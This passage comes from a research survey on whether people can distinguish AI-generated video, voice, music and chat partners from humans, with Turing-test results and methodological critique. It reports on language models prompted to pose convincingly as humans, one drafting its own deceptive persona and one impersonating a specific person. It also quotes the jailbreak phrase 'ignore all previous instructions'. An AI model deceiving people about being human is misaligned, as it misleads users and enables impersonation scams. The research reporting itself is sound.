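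These reviewers had more practice than typical viewers. Nearly 18,000 videos received three judgments each, so each reviewer must have made about 2,700 judgments on average. Ordinary viewers would probably do worse. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists caught 44.5% of the AI clips and mistook 33% of the real ones for AI, which gives a d′ of 0.3.

The table puts the main tests on the same scale. Xue and colleagues reported their own d′, and the other values are calculated from the two percentages. For Liang and colleagues, "uncertain" responses are counted as answers other than "AI".

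| Test | Generators | AI clips caught | Real clips called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 and two others (2025) | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney (2025) | 62% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Runway | Gen-4.5 (2025–26) | 56% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven models (July 2025–March 2026) | 53% | 24% | 0.77 |
| Liang and colleagues | Nine models (up to 2026) | 60% | 23% | 1.01 |

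People can still tell current AI video from real footage to some extent, but they miss around four or five in every ten AI clips. The d′ values don't fall as the generators get newer, but the judges and subjects also changed between tests, so this doesn't show that video has stopped improving. The results also depend heavily on the generator. In the test by Liang and colleagues, Seedance 2.0 would have a d′ of about 0.5 and OmniWeaving about 1.4, a wider gap than between any two rows of the table.

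At least three of these five tests used silent clips, although Veo 3 and some of its competitors can also generate speech and background noise. In the older test by Cooke and colleagues, adding sound to the same clips raised accuracy from 50.7% to 55.9%. But sound could also mislead participants, who identified 49% of the clips in which both picture and voice were synthetic and only 43.4% of those that paired a synthetic picture with a genuine voice.

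## Can people recognise synthetic voices and music?

In most tests, listeners judge about 64–80% of voices correctly. Clones of real speakers can be much harder to judge, and in one set of experiments people could barely tell them from human recordings.

Speech researchers have run large listening tests since 2005, long before anyone tested people on chatbot prose or AI portraits. They have also played old synthetic voices to new listeners, which lets them compare systems from different years.

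### Rating voices from 1 to 5

Speech researchers usually ask listeners how natural a voice sounds, not whether it is human. In the standard test, a listener hears one clip at a time and rates it from 1 to 5. The average rating is called the mean opinion score, or MOS.

The Blizzard Challenge is the best-known series of these tests. The organisers give every team the same recordings of a speaker, each team builds a synthesiser from them, and a single listening test compares the results. In the 2023 edition, 18 teams built French voices (Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023, *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023*). The Voice Conversion Challenge, which began in 2016, does the same for software that makes one person's speech sound like another's.

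The date at which synthetic speech first matched recorded speech depends on the test used. In the 2021 Blizzard Challenge, which used Spanish, Microsoft's system scored significantly higher than all the others, and its score was not significantly different from the original speaker's (*DelightfulTTS*, 2021). A later retest of older voices suggests that the best system from 2010 had already come that close, though the retest was worse at detecting small differences.

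Two voices can get about the same MOS and still sound different. *MuLanTTS* (2023) reports that Microsoft's 2023 entry scored 4.3, against 4.4 for the real recording. The same challenge also used MUSHRA, in which listeners compare several versions of a sentence directly, and there the system scored 0.75 and the recording 0.94. People noticed a clear difference when they could compare the versions, much as judges of AI portraits did better with two pictures side by side.

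Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) warn reviewers in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* that a test that finds no significant difference may have been too weak to detect one. They also point to extensive evidence that MOS tests of naturalness have become saturated, meaning they no longer separate good systems well.

### Why scores from different years don't compare

A rating of 4 has no fixed meaning, because listeners judge a voice partly against the other voices in the test and tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale. The same synthesiser can therefore get a higher rating in a test with crude ones than in a test with better ones.

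Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, ran a new listening test on leading speech synthesis systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013. The modern systems sounded more natural than the old ones, but less natural than the human voice.

The researchers later extended this work to four experiments in a paper on the limits of the mean opinion score. According to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the research centre that led the work, the presence of both better and worse systems shifted the scores. The researchers recommend more robust methods such as MUSHRA until something better is available.

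The Blizzard Challenge has also changed its material. It used American audiobooks in 2013, British children's audiobooks from 2015 to 2018, Mandarin in 2019 and French in 2023. Outside the challenge, researchers run the test in different ways. In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) surveyed papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that most didn't report the labels on the scale or the instructions given to listeners. Sometimes it was unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality.

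### Linking old results with a new test

The remedy is linking, which means testing old AI outputs again with new judges so that results from different years share a scale. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, did this for speech. Their method had five steps:

1. They collected the original audio. This was possible because both challenges publish their samples and ratings. With some systems from an open-source toolkit called ESPnet, they had 187 sources of speech from 2008 to 2020, including human recordings.
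2. They chose 38 samples from each source, balancing the types of text where they could, and gave all the audio the same sampling rate and loudness.
3. They recruited 304 new listeners. Each heard one sample from every source, so old and new systems faced the same people in the same test.
4. They compared the new ratings with the original ones, to see whether the old results held up.
5. They compared each year's best system with human recordings from the same year, as well as with the best systems from other years.

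In the fourth step, the order of the systems within each challenge hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 (1 would mean exactly the same order), but their scores typically moved by between a quarter and three-quarters of a point. The old results are therefore a good guide to which entrants in a challenge sounded best, but not to how entrants from different years compare.

These are the new scores for the best Blizzard systems:

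| Challenge | Best system's score in the retest | Significantly different from human speech? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.63 | Yes |
| 2009 | 3.87 | Yes |
| 2010 | 4.27 | No |
| 2011 | 4.12 | Yes |
| 2013 | 4.01 | No |
| 2016 | 3.63 | No |

Even on a shared scale, the scores from 2008 to 2016 don't reliably measure progress in speech synthesis, because the challenges used different speakers and texts, and listeners had preferences about those too. This could explain why the scores show no progress over that period. Listeners gave human recordings of news an average of 4.36 and human recordings of books 4.09. They also preferred the 2009 recordings to the 2008 ones, although the speaker was the same, probably because the audio was cleaner.

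Human recordings from the same year help to correct for this. Cooper and Yamagishi adjusted for how each listener had rated each challenge, then measured how far every system fell short of that year's human speech. The gap between the best system and human speech shrank year by year, apart from an unusually good system in 2010.

The "No" entries in the table are less convincing. According to the history of the Voice Conversion Challenge in *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (2023), the original listening tests found the best systems of 2018 and 2020 less natural than human speech. The retest found no significant difference for either. It included many more systems, so it needed a stricter statistical correction, which makes real differences easier to miss. Its lower sampling rate also removed high frequencies that might have revealed some systems as synthetic, and its listeners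 were native Japanese speakers rating English.

Linking would work for discrimination tests too. Suppose that judges in 2022 were right about 60% of the items in a test of one image generator, and that judges in 2026 were also right 60% of the time with a newer one. It would look as if image generators had stood still. Now suppose that the 2026 judges also saw the 2022 items, mixed in with the new ones, and got 75% of them right. The judges have become better at spotting AI images, and the newer generator is harder to recognise by 15 points. (These numbers are invented.)

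The old items have to include the human ones, since a judge's false alarm rate may also have changed. Researchers also have to repeat the exercise as new models appear, because each new set of items changes the context. *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper, 2025) makes the underlying point that researchers can't simply pool ratings from separate listening tests.

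### Real or AI?

Tests of whether people can tell real voices from synthetic ones are more recent. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who correctly identified 73% of the fakes. Results were about the same in English and Mandarin, and hearing examples of fake speech first helped only slightly. The test covered a narrow range of speech, with one speaker in each language and clips of 2 to 11 seconds.

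Other early results were similar. Müller and colleagues reported 80% accuracy in 2022, using 107 speakers, and Warren and colleagues reported 73% in 2024. None of these three studies used the best commercial voice generators.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that can copy a voice from a short recording. They then ran two studies with different listeners and questions.

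In the first, 304 people heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people who sounded alike, so listeners weren't just answering "same" every time.

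In the second study, 300 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They had heard two examples of each beforehand, but didn't know that half the clips were AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, for an accuracy of 64% and a d′ of about 0.7.

Only the second of these results is comparable with other discrimination tests. The first study measured how closely a clone resembles a particular person. A clone can sound like someone's sister and still sound artificial, and a listener who has no reason to suspect AI may put the oddness down to a bad connection. The two results together therefore don't show that clones fool people 80% of the time.

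Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. That's plausible, but the study didn't test it, because listeners only heard recordings.

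Six of the recordings, all of them real, were correctly identified by everyone who heard them. These contained "ums", mouth clicks and background noise. However, noise wasn't a reliable cue across the whole set, and a caller using a cloned voice could easily add some.

### Do clones sound more human than people?

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether AI voices produce the effect that other researchers had found with AI faces. They ran three experiments in October 2024, each with 50 British listeners and the same 40 human recordings. The first added 40 generic voices that ElevenLabs had invented, the second added clones of the 40 human speakers, and the third added both.

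The table also gives the result from Barrington and colleagues. Accuracy gives AI and human voices equal weight.

| Test | AI voices caught | Human voices called AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 33% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices only | 59% | 19% | 70% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 42% | 38% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices in the mixed test | 61% | 28% | 67% |
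| Lavan and colleagues, clones in the mixed test | 30% | 28% | 51% |

Listeners could barely tell the clones from human voices, with a d′ of 0.10 when the clones were the only AI voices and 0.13 in the mixed test. But they didn't call the clones human significantly more often than the real recordings, so there was no hyperrealism overall. Some clones sounded more real than the person they copied, although each comparison used only one short sentence from each voice.

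(For the generic voices in the mixed test, the paper gives a d′ of 2.93. That doesn't fit the percentages in the same paper, which give about 0.9.)

Listeners wrongly called 19% of the human recordings AI when they heard them alongside generic voices, but 38% when they heard them alongside clones, even though the recordings and the question were the same. The same kind of context effect shifts mean opinion scores, and asking a yes-or-no question doesn't prevent it.

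Differences in method may explain why listeners did so much worse here than in the study by Barrington and colleagues, even though both used ElevenLabs clones. Lavan and colleagues cloned each person from about four minutes of speech, while Barrington and colleagues used the answers to just two prompts. Lavan's team also removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, including the human ones, which took away the kind of detail that had made some real voices easy to recognise. They regenerated AI clips that had obvious flaws. All their clips were scripted too, and 52% is close to the 57% that Barrington's follow-up found for scripted speech.

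Voices that were more often recognised as AI weren't trusted less. In the first experiment, before listeners knew that any of the voices were artificial, they rated the generic AI voices as slightly more trustworthy than the human ones and much more dominant.

### Newer results

The highest recent score comes from a 2026 study by Yoon, Oh and Kent, in which 36 native Korean speakers correctly identified the type of voice in 75.4% of trials. Ramos, whose review includes the study, doesn't name the system that made the voices, so the result can't be placed on a timeline of models. The sample is also small, so the plausible range is about 59% to 87% if each listener counts as a single observation, which is how Ramos calculates margins of error.

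Ramos finds that people recognise synthetic voices more often than AI text, but only three voice studies met the review's criteria. Ramos lists one of these, by Lavan and colleagues, among the studies where people beat chance, which is true for its generic voices but hardly for its cloned ones.

Training has so far done little to help people recognise AI voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices. Their brains registered differences between AI and real voices, but the listeners became no better at telling them apart.

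An AI voice can be more convincing than a human impression. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with a total of 2,215 people. Participants found fake videos of politicians harder to recognise when the speech was computer-generated than when it came from a voice actor, even though the videos were otherwise the same.

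### Music

The most widely quoted figure for music comes from the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. In November 2025 they announced that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music after listening to three tracks.

Like Runway's 90% figure for video, the 97% figure is the share of people who failed a short test, not an error rate for individual songs. If passing required classifying all three tracks correctly, 87.5% of people would fail if they guessed. The 97% failure rate would then be worse than chance, perhaps because the songs were misleading or because some people answered that they didn't know.

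*Echoes of Humanity*, a 2025 study by Figueiredo and colleagues, is more useful for measuring whether listeners can tell AI music from human music. Listeners heard a human song and one that people had made with Suno, a commercial music generator, and had to choose which was AI-generated. They picked out the AI song more reliably when the two songs were similar. When one song is heavy metal and the other is a piano ballad, most of the differences a listener notices have nothing to do with AI.

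## Can people tell a chatbot from a person in conversation?

In text chats of five to fifteen minutes, people usually can't tell a good language model from a person if the model has instructions about what kind of person to play. When the model has no such instructions, people do better than chance but still make many mistakes.

Most judges in these tests make small talk, although they could ask anything and press for a better answer. That freedom ought to give them an advantage over someone judging a poem or a recording, who can only examine the work itself.

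### Two-party and three-party tests

In a two-party Turing test (a single-item design), the judge chats with one partner and then decides whether it was a person or a machine. In a three-party test (a forced choice), the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time, knows there is one of each, and has to pick the human.

The three-party test is usually harder for the machine. Jones and Bergen (2026) explain in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that the judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of with a general idea of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one partner is human, so a tendency to answer "human" can't help the machine.

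The score in a three-party test is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the AI as the human. If judges can't tell the difference, it will be 50%. Two-party tests measure the share of games in which judges call the AI human. That figure has to be compared with how often the same judges call real people human, because 50% has no special meaning in a two-party test.

### From the Loebner Prize to GPT-4

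In 1991, Hugh Loebner founded an annual contest for programs that imitate people in conversation. In the early contests, judges could discuss only one topic, which their conversation partner chose. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that later rules offered a silver medal and $25,000 to a program that convinced half the jury. The contest adopted the three-party format in 2004 and last took place in 2019. The organisers of a separate event in 2014 announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, but other researchers disputed the claim. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its odd replies.

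The largest test so far was "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. According to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), players correctly identified their partner 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. The bots ran on language models whose persona prompts gave them backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes. Some bots left in the middle of a game.

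In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a two-party test on a public website. With the most successful prompt, judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games. The figure was 20% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist.

Judges called the chatbot human 49.7% of the time and real people 66% of the time, so they did somewhat better than chance at telling them apart. In the terms used for other discrimination tests, the hit rate (chatbots called AI) was 50.3% and the false alarm rate (people called AI) was 34%, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. In a 2024 follow-up, judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games and real people in 67%, for a similar d′ of about 0.3. The forced-choice formula implies that judges with this sensitivity would pick GPT-4 as the human in about 40% of three-party games.

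### A three-party test with 1,023 games

Jones and Bergen then moved to the three-party format. They released the first results in March 2025 and published the full study in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify.

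The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the AI's replies arrived after a short delay, as if someone were typing. Judges got no feedback between rounds. A typical game contained eight messages and lasted about four minutes. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses the transcripts to test language models as judges.

The table shows the win rates. LLaMa-3.1-405B is an openly available model from Meta.

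| AI system and release | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025), persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (2024), persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA (1960s) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (2024), no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Even the prompt without a persona explained that the language model was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also described the chat interface and summarised recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The persona raised the win rate by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.5 and 18 for LLaMa.

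Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models, so 73% is the result for the best combination they found. They measured it in new games, so it isn't a lucky score from those trials, but it doesn't show how a model would do with an ordinary user's prompt.

Differences in prompts also make it easy to overstate progress between models. GPT-4.5 scored 73% with a persona prompt, while GPT-4o scored 21% without one. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36%. In an earlier two-party test, judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time, but it had a persona prompt then. Its fall from 77% to 21% therefore combines the effects of a harder format and a weaker prompt, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

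### Why include a program from the 1960s?

A machine passes this test if judges fail to tell it from a person. But judges who click at random will also fail, however bad the machine is. The study included ELIZA to check for this. Judges picked the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so they can't all have been guessing.

ELIZA is a fairly weak check on the judges because it is an easy opponent. Judges who spot it most of the time might still miss small differences that a more careful group would notice. ELIZA's 23% win rate is consistent with judges guessing in nearly half of the games and being right in all the others. Some of its wins had a different cause, though, as judges who picked it as the human sometimes explained that it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

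Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's result at all, because it pulls a win rate towards 50%. Converting the win rates to d′ makes the difference clearer. The judge's accuracy is 100% minus the win rate, so:

ELIZA: d′ = √2 · z(77%) = 1.41 × 0.74 = 1.04

GPT-4.5 with persona: d′ = √2 · z(27%) = 1.41 × (−0.61) = −0.86

A negative d′ means that judges noticed a difference but misread it. Other researchers found the same hyperrealism with faces and poems. GPT-4.5 without a persona had a d′ of about 0.5, so the persona prompt made a bigger difference on this scale than replacing ELIZA with GPT-4.5.

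Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, so a model can beat a real person by better fitting the judge's idea of a person. The human players had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played a slangy, introverted 19-year-old.

### Do longer conversations help?

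Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute test with fifteen-minute games, and this time they didn't let anyone finish early. They recruited 205 new people through Prolific, who played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 (2025) with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. They still did no better than chance against either language model, although GPT-5's lead over the human players was only marginally significant.

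The extra time may have helped judges a little. The fair comparison is with the earlier Prolific group, in which LLaMa won 65% of its games and ELIZA 27%. Both scored about ten points lower in the longer games. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but both are in the same direction. GPT-5's 59% is also well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 won with Prolific judges. Because GPT-5 is a different model and its judges had three times as long to talk, the lower score doesn't show that it is worse at imitating people, but it isn't evidence of improvement either.

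### Judges who caught the machine

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model. They tested 37 judges at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, in person and with no time limit, and 36 of them identified the machine. As a benchmark, they also ran Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Only 16 of another 37 judges identified the man.

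Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies to the absence of a time limit. Time alone can't explain it, because their games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, slightly less than in Jones and Bergen's longer test, where the models won more than half their games. The prompt is a more likely cause. It had GPT-4-Turbo play a student at the university but answer in formal language, nearly the reverse of the slangy persona that worked so well in California.

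The judges probably mattered too. GPT-4-Turbo won 3% of its games, while even ELIZA did far better against Jones and Bergen's judges. Someone who comes to a laboratory to play a single game may take it more seriously than someone playing several rounds online.

The machine also did badly in a smaller test by Restrepo Echavarría, in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. They said they recognized it because its answers were more intelligent than the human's. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) objects that such limited data can't establish that the model fails, and defends both the two-party and three-party formats as valid. Nine out of ten is very unlikely to be luck, but the test covered only one model under one set of instructions.

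### A test in Finnish

All the tests that models had passed were in English, mostly with American judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to struggle in Finnish because much less Finnish text is available for training and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They preregistered this prediction and ran 36 three-party games with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026.

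The prediction was wrong. At the end of their games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The model passed because the result didn't differ significantly from chance, but with so few games, judges' true accuracy could be from about 32% to 63%.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than Jones and Bergen's, but judges asked only about five questions on average, and each participant was also answering another judge's questions at the same time. The extra time therefore may not have made the test much harder. The model also had instructions to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

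Bergen had suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can seem human but may not be able to work out for themselves how to do it. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model and asked it to write the persona prompt. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly, leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. It also warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only the rule about length. Users may therefore no longer need any skill at writing prompts, but the study had no comparison group without the persona, so it doesn't show how much the persona helped.

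### Which questions expose the machine?

Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. They asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better judges whatever they typed.

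Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful, since models can imitate the large amount of human writing on such subjects. Judges did better when they noticed a partner avoiding questions, or when they took ignorance as a sign of a human. For example, a person may well not know the capital of Burkina Faso, but a model has to imitate that ignorance to pass as human.

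The students were better judges than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. They also asked more logic and maths questions, but this doesn't fully explain their advantage, because they did better with nearly every approach. When choosing between a fellow student and GPT-4.5 with its persona, they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human 69% of the time.

In Finland, informal language was the most misleading clue. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human 23 times, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. The model had usually written the colloquial reply. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal history or for known weaknesses of language models, although the result for known weaknesses wasn't quite statistically reliable.

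Specialist experience may be harder to fake than general experience. In Segersven's earlier test among rock climbers, the model used the slang and facts correctly but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers can compare such answers with their own experience, whereas a judge who asks a stranger about the wind on their face has little to check the answer against.

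### Group conversations and speech

Di Maio and colleagues put people and AI agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked everyone which of the others were human. Seventeen people, most with a background in computing, took part in this "Turing Hotel". The agents used four fairly small, openly available models.

The human participants' accuracy was 72%, but half of the guests they labelled human were AI agents. If these figures count each judgment separately, as they appear to, somebody who called every guest an AI would also have scored 72%. The participants could still tell people and AI agents apart fairly well, since their answers work out at a hit rate of about 75% and a false alarm rate of about 34%, for a d′ of 1.1.

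The agents were easier to identify because their messages were more than three times as long as the human ones, which averaged about five words. The agents' messages also contained about half as many spelling mistakes. A better prompt could fix much of this, so the result is weak evidence of what stronger models could do in a group.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people to read group discussions instead of joining them. Participants saw real Reddit threads next to AI versions of the same discussion and correctly picked the human one 61% of the time. Their accuracy was 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3 70B, with neither model given a persona. The most successful readers often mentioned the AI's tone, which lacked sarcasm and humour. Longer threads didn't reliably help. Accuracy was highest with eight comments and close to chance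 with sixteen, perhaps because people stopped reading carefully.

A machine has more to get wrong in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listening to spoken dialogues correctly identified 84% of those between a person and a machine and 70% of those between two people. This gives a d′ of about 1.5, far higher than for the best models in text.

### Imitating someone the judge knows

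A model that can pass as some young person on the internet may not be able to pass as someone you know. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system to imitate Wellyanto. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model from Google, with a personality test, a short autobiography and an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations. For each reply, the system searched the archive for similar exchanges and added them to the prompt.

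Twenty of Wellyanto's friends and colleagues then played a game in which they chatted with two partners and had to pick which one was really him. They didn't know that an AI was involved. In ten games, the partners were the system and another friend imitating Wellyanto, and players picked the system seven times. In twenty games, the partners were the system and Wellyanto himself, and players again picked the system seven times. Both results are compatible with chance. In the second set, the system's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

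The game was also hard without any AI. When groups of three friends played it among themselves, judges recognised the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%. Players had to discuss an assigned problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof. The rules banned the personal questions that friends would ask outside a laboratory, which would have settled who the real person was.

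When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. The system tended to overdo Wellyanto's style, repeating his greetings and emojis. One judge noticed that it used "let's gooooo" much too early in the conversation. It also didn't push back when a friend insulted it, and it ignored a mention of a trip they had taken together.

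For *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Wellyanto and colleagues used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages to generate replies in that person's style. They report that the replies were much more convincing to strangers than to people who knew the volunteer. A scammer may therefore find it easier to impersonate someone to their bank than to their friends.

### Hours, weeks and better judges

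Nobody knows how well these models would do against more skilled or motivated judges. Jones and Bergen didn't recruit experts in AI or psychology, pay judges for correct answers or let them practise with feedback. In their 2024 test, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. In the newer study, neither knowledge of language models nor regular chatbot use had a consistent effect, but that doesn't rule out a small number of very good judges. The newest model in any of these text tests is ChatGPT 5.2, so the results leave out systems released in 2026.

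Much longer contact is untested too. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research proposal about AI copies of individual people, reports finding no study in which judges talked to such a copy over weeks or months. Judges might do better with that much time, because long-term users of AI companions often complain that the system forgets things or fails to pick up where the last conversation ended. A fifteen-minute chat is too short to reveal this weakness.

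## What can make a single study's result misleading?

A score can change by ten points or more, even with the same AI, depending on how researchers choose the items, brief the judges and analyse the answers.

### Picking the best images

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of curation, which is when researchers select the most convincing AI outputs. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 visitors to a public website judged whether images were real or AI-generated, about 750,000 times in total, and learned the right answer after each judgment. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers had picked those 450 from more than 3,000, mainly for their realism.

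Visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs. The researchers wanted to study ambiguous cases, so they left out 68 AI images that more than 90% of visitors had identified. Including those images would raise the 76% to about 79%.

To measure the effect of their own selection, the researchers reran the prompts for 39 of the chosen images at least 11 times each and kept every result. The chosen images were harder to spot than 84% of the 482 new ones. Selection had lowered the hit rate by about 8 percentage points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. Hit rates for the three generators' portraits differed by only three points in the main phase, so the choice of images affected the results more than the choice of generator.

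The gap was 31 points for the chosen images that only 30–50% of visitors had caught, and 4 points for those that more than 80% had caught. Part of that pattern would appear even if nobody had chosen the images deliberately, because an image that fools most people is an extreme case, and another attempt at the same prompt will usually be easier to spot.

Selecting the best outputs makes sense in a study of what a determined faker could achieve, but it makes progress harder to track, because one team may try each prompt twice and another fifty times. Choosing the best of several persona prompts for a chatbot raises the same problem. The simplest remedy is to use the first output every time, as Runway did with its video clips, or to report results for both selected and unselected items.

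Viewing time had an effect of similar size. After a visitor's first five images, the website varied the time limit at random. The hit rate was 72% after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. For real photographs, accuracy stopped improving at about five seconds.

The type of scene mattered less. Visitors caught 73% of AI portraits, 77% of full-length figures, 76% of posed groups and 73% of candid group shots. Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to judge, but candid groups were the most complex scenes and hardly easier than portraits. Portraits and posed groups differed more clearly among the most convincing images. About 16% of the portraits were in the hardest tenth of images, compared with 3% of the posed groups.

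The researchers also looked for visible faults in the 218 images that fewer than 80% of visitors had recognized as AI-generated. The most common kind, in 59% of them, was an object that couldn't work, such as a backpack strap that merged into a jacket. But only 21% of visitors' comments mentioned such faults, while 61% mentioned anatomy. Images with faulty objects, odd anatomy or an artificial style all had average hit rates of 64–65%. Looking longer helped visitors most with the faulty objects. Having several faults didn't necessarily make an image easy to recognize, and one with all three kinds had a hit rate of 38%.

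### The human side of the comparison

Accuracy on individual real photographs ranged from 28% to 92% in the same experiment. If Kamali and colleagues had chosen photographs that visitors got right only half the time, overall accuracy would have been 63% instead of 75%, with the same AI images. They reduced this problem by basing the AI images on scenes from the real photographs. Without such matching, judges may be responding to differences in subject or between professional and amateur work.

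A newer problem in studies of text is that the "human" items may come from a chatbot. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) suggests how common this could be. In the experiment, 21 people had a chatbot available on the same screen while they wrote short opinion pieces about remote work. Twelve saw a warning that detection software would analyse their text, and nine didn't. Of the 41 pieces, 35 overlapped heavily with a chatbot reply, and the typical piece was close to a straight copy.

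The 251 judges then compared 1,999 pairs, each with one piece by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the piece "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. In most pairs, though, both texts came largely from the chatbot, which the judges didn't know, so the 54% isn't a measure of accuracy in the usual sense.

The experiment was designed this way, but the same thing could happen by accident in any study that pays people to write at home. Suppose judges would be right 70% of the time if all the supposedly human texts were genuine. If half of those texts came from a chatbot, the judges' measured accuracy would fall to 60%, because correctly identifying them as AI would count as an error. If 35 out of 41 did, it would fall to 53%.

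Researchers can avoid this by using texts written before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 or by watching people write. But the topics of older texts can reveal when they were written, and the texts may have been in a model's training data.

### Too few items

More judges can't make up for too few items. The margin of error that Kamali and colleagues report for their experiment implies that hit rates for individual AI images had a standard deviation of about 15 points. A team that drew five of those images at random could therefore get an average anywhere from 63% to 89%. With 25 images the range would be 70–82%, and with 100 it would be 73–79%.

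Groh and colleagues describe a case where the choice of videos probably affected the result. In one experiment, people did significantly better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos in a set of 166. Another team used 11 of those videos and found no evidence that people could detect the fakes.

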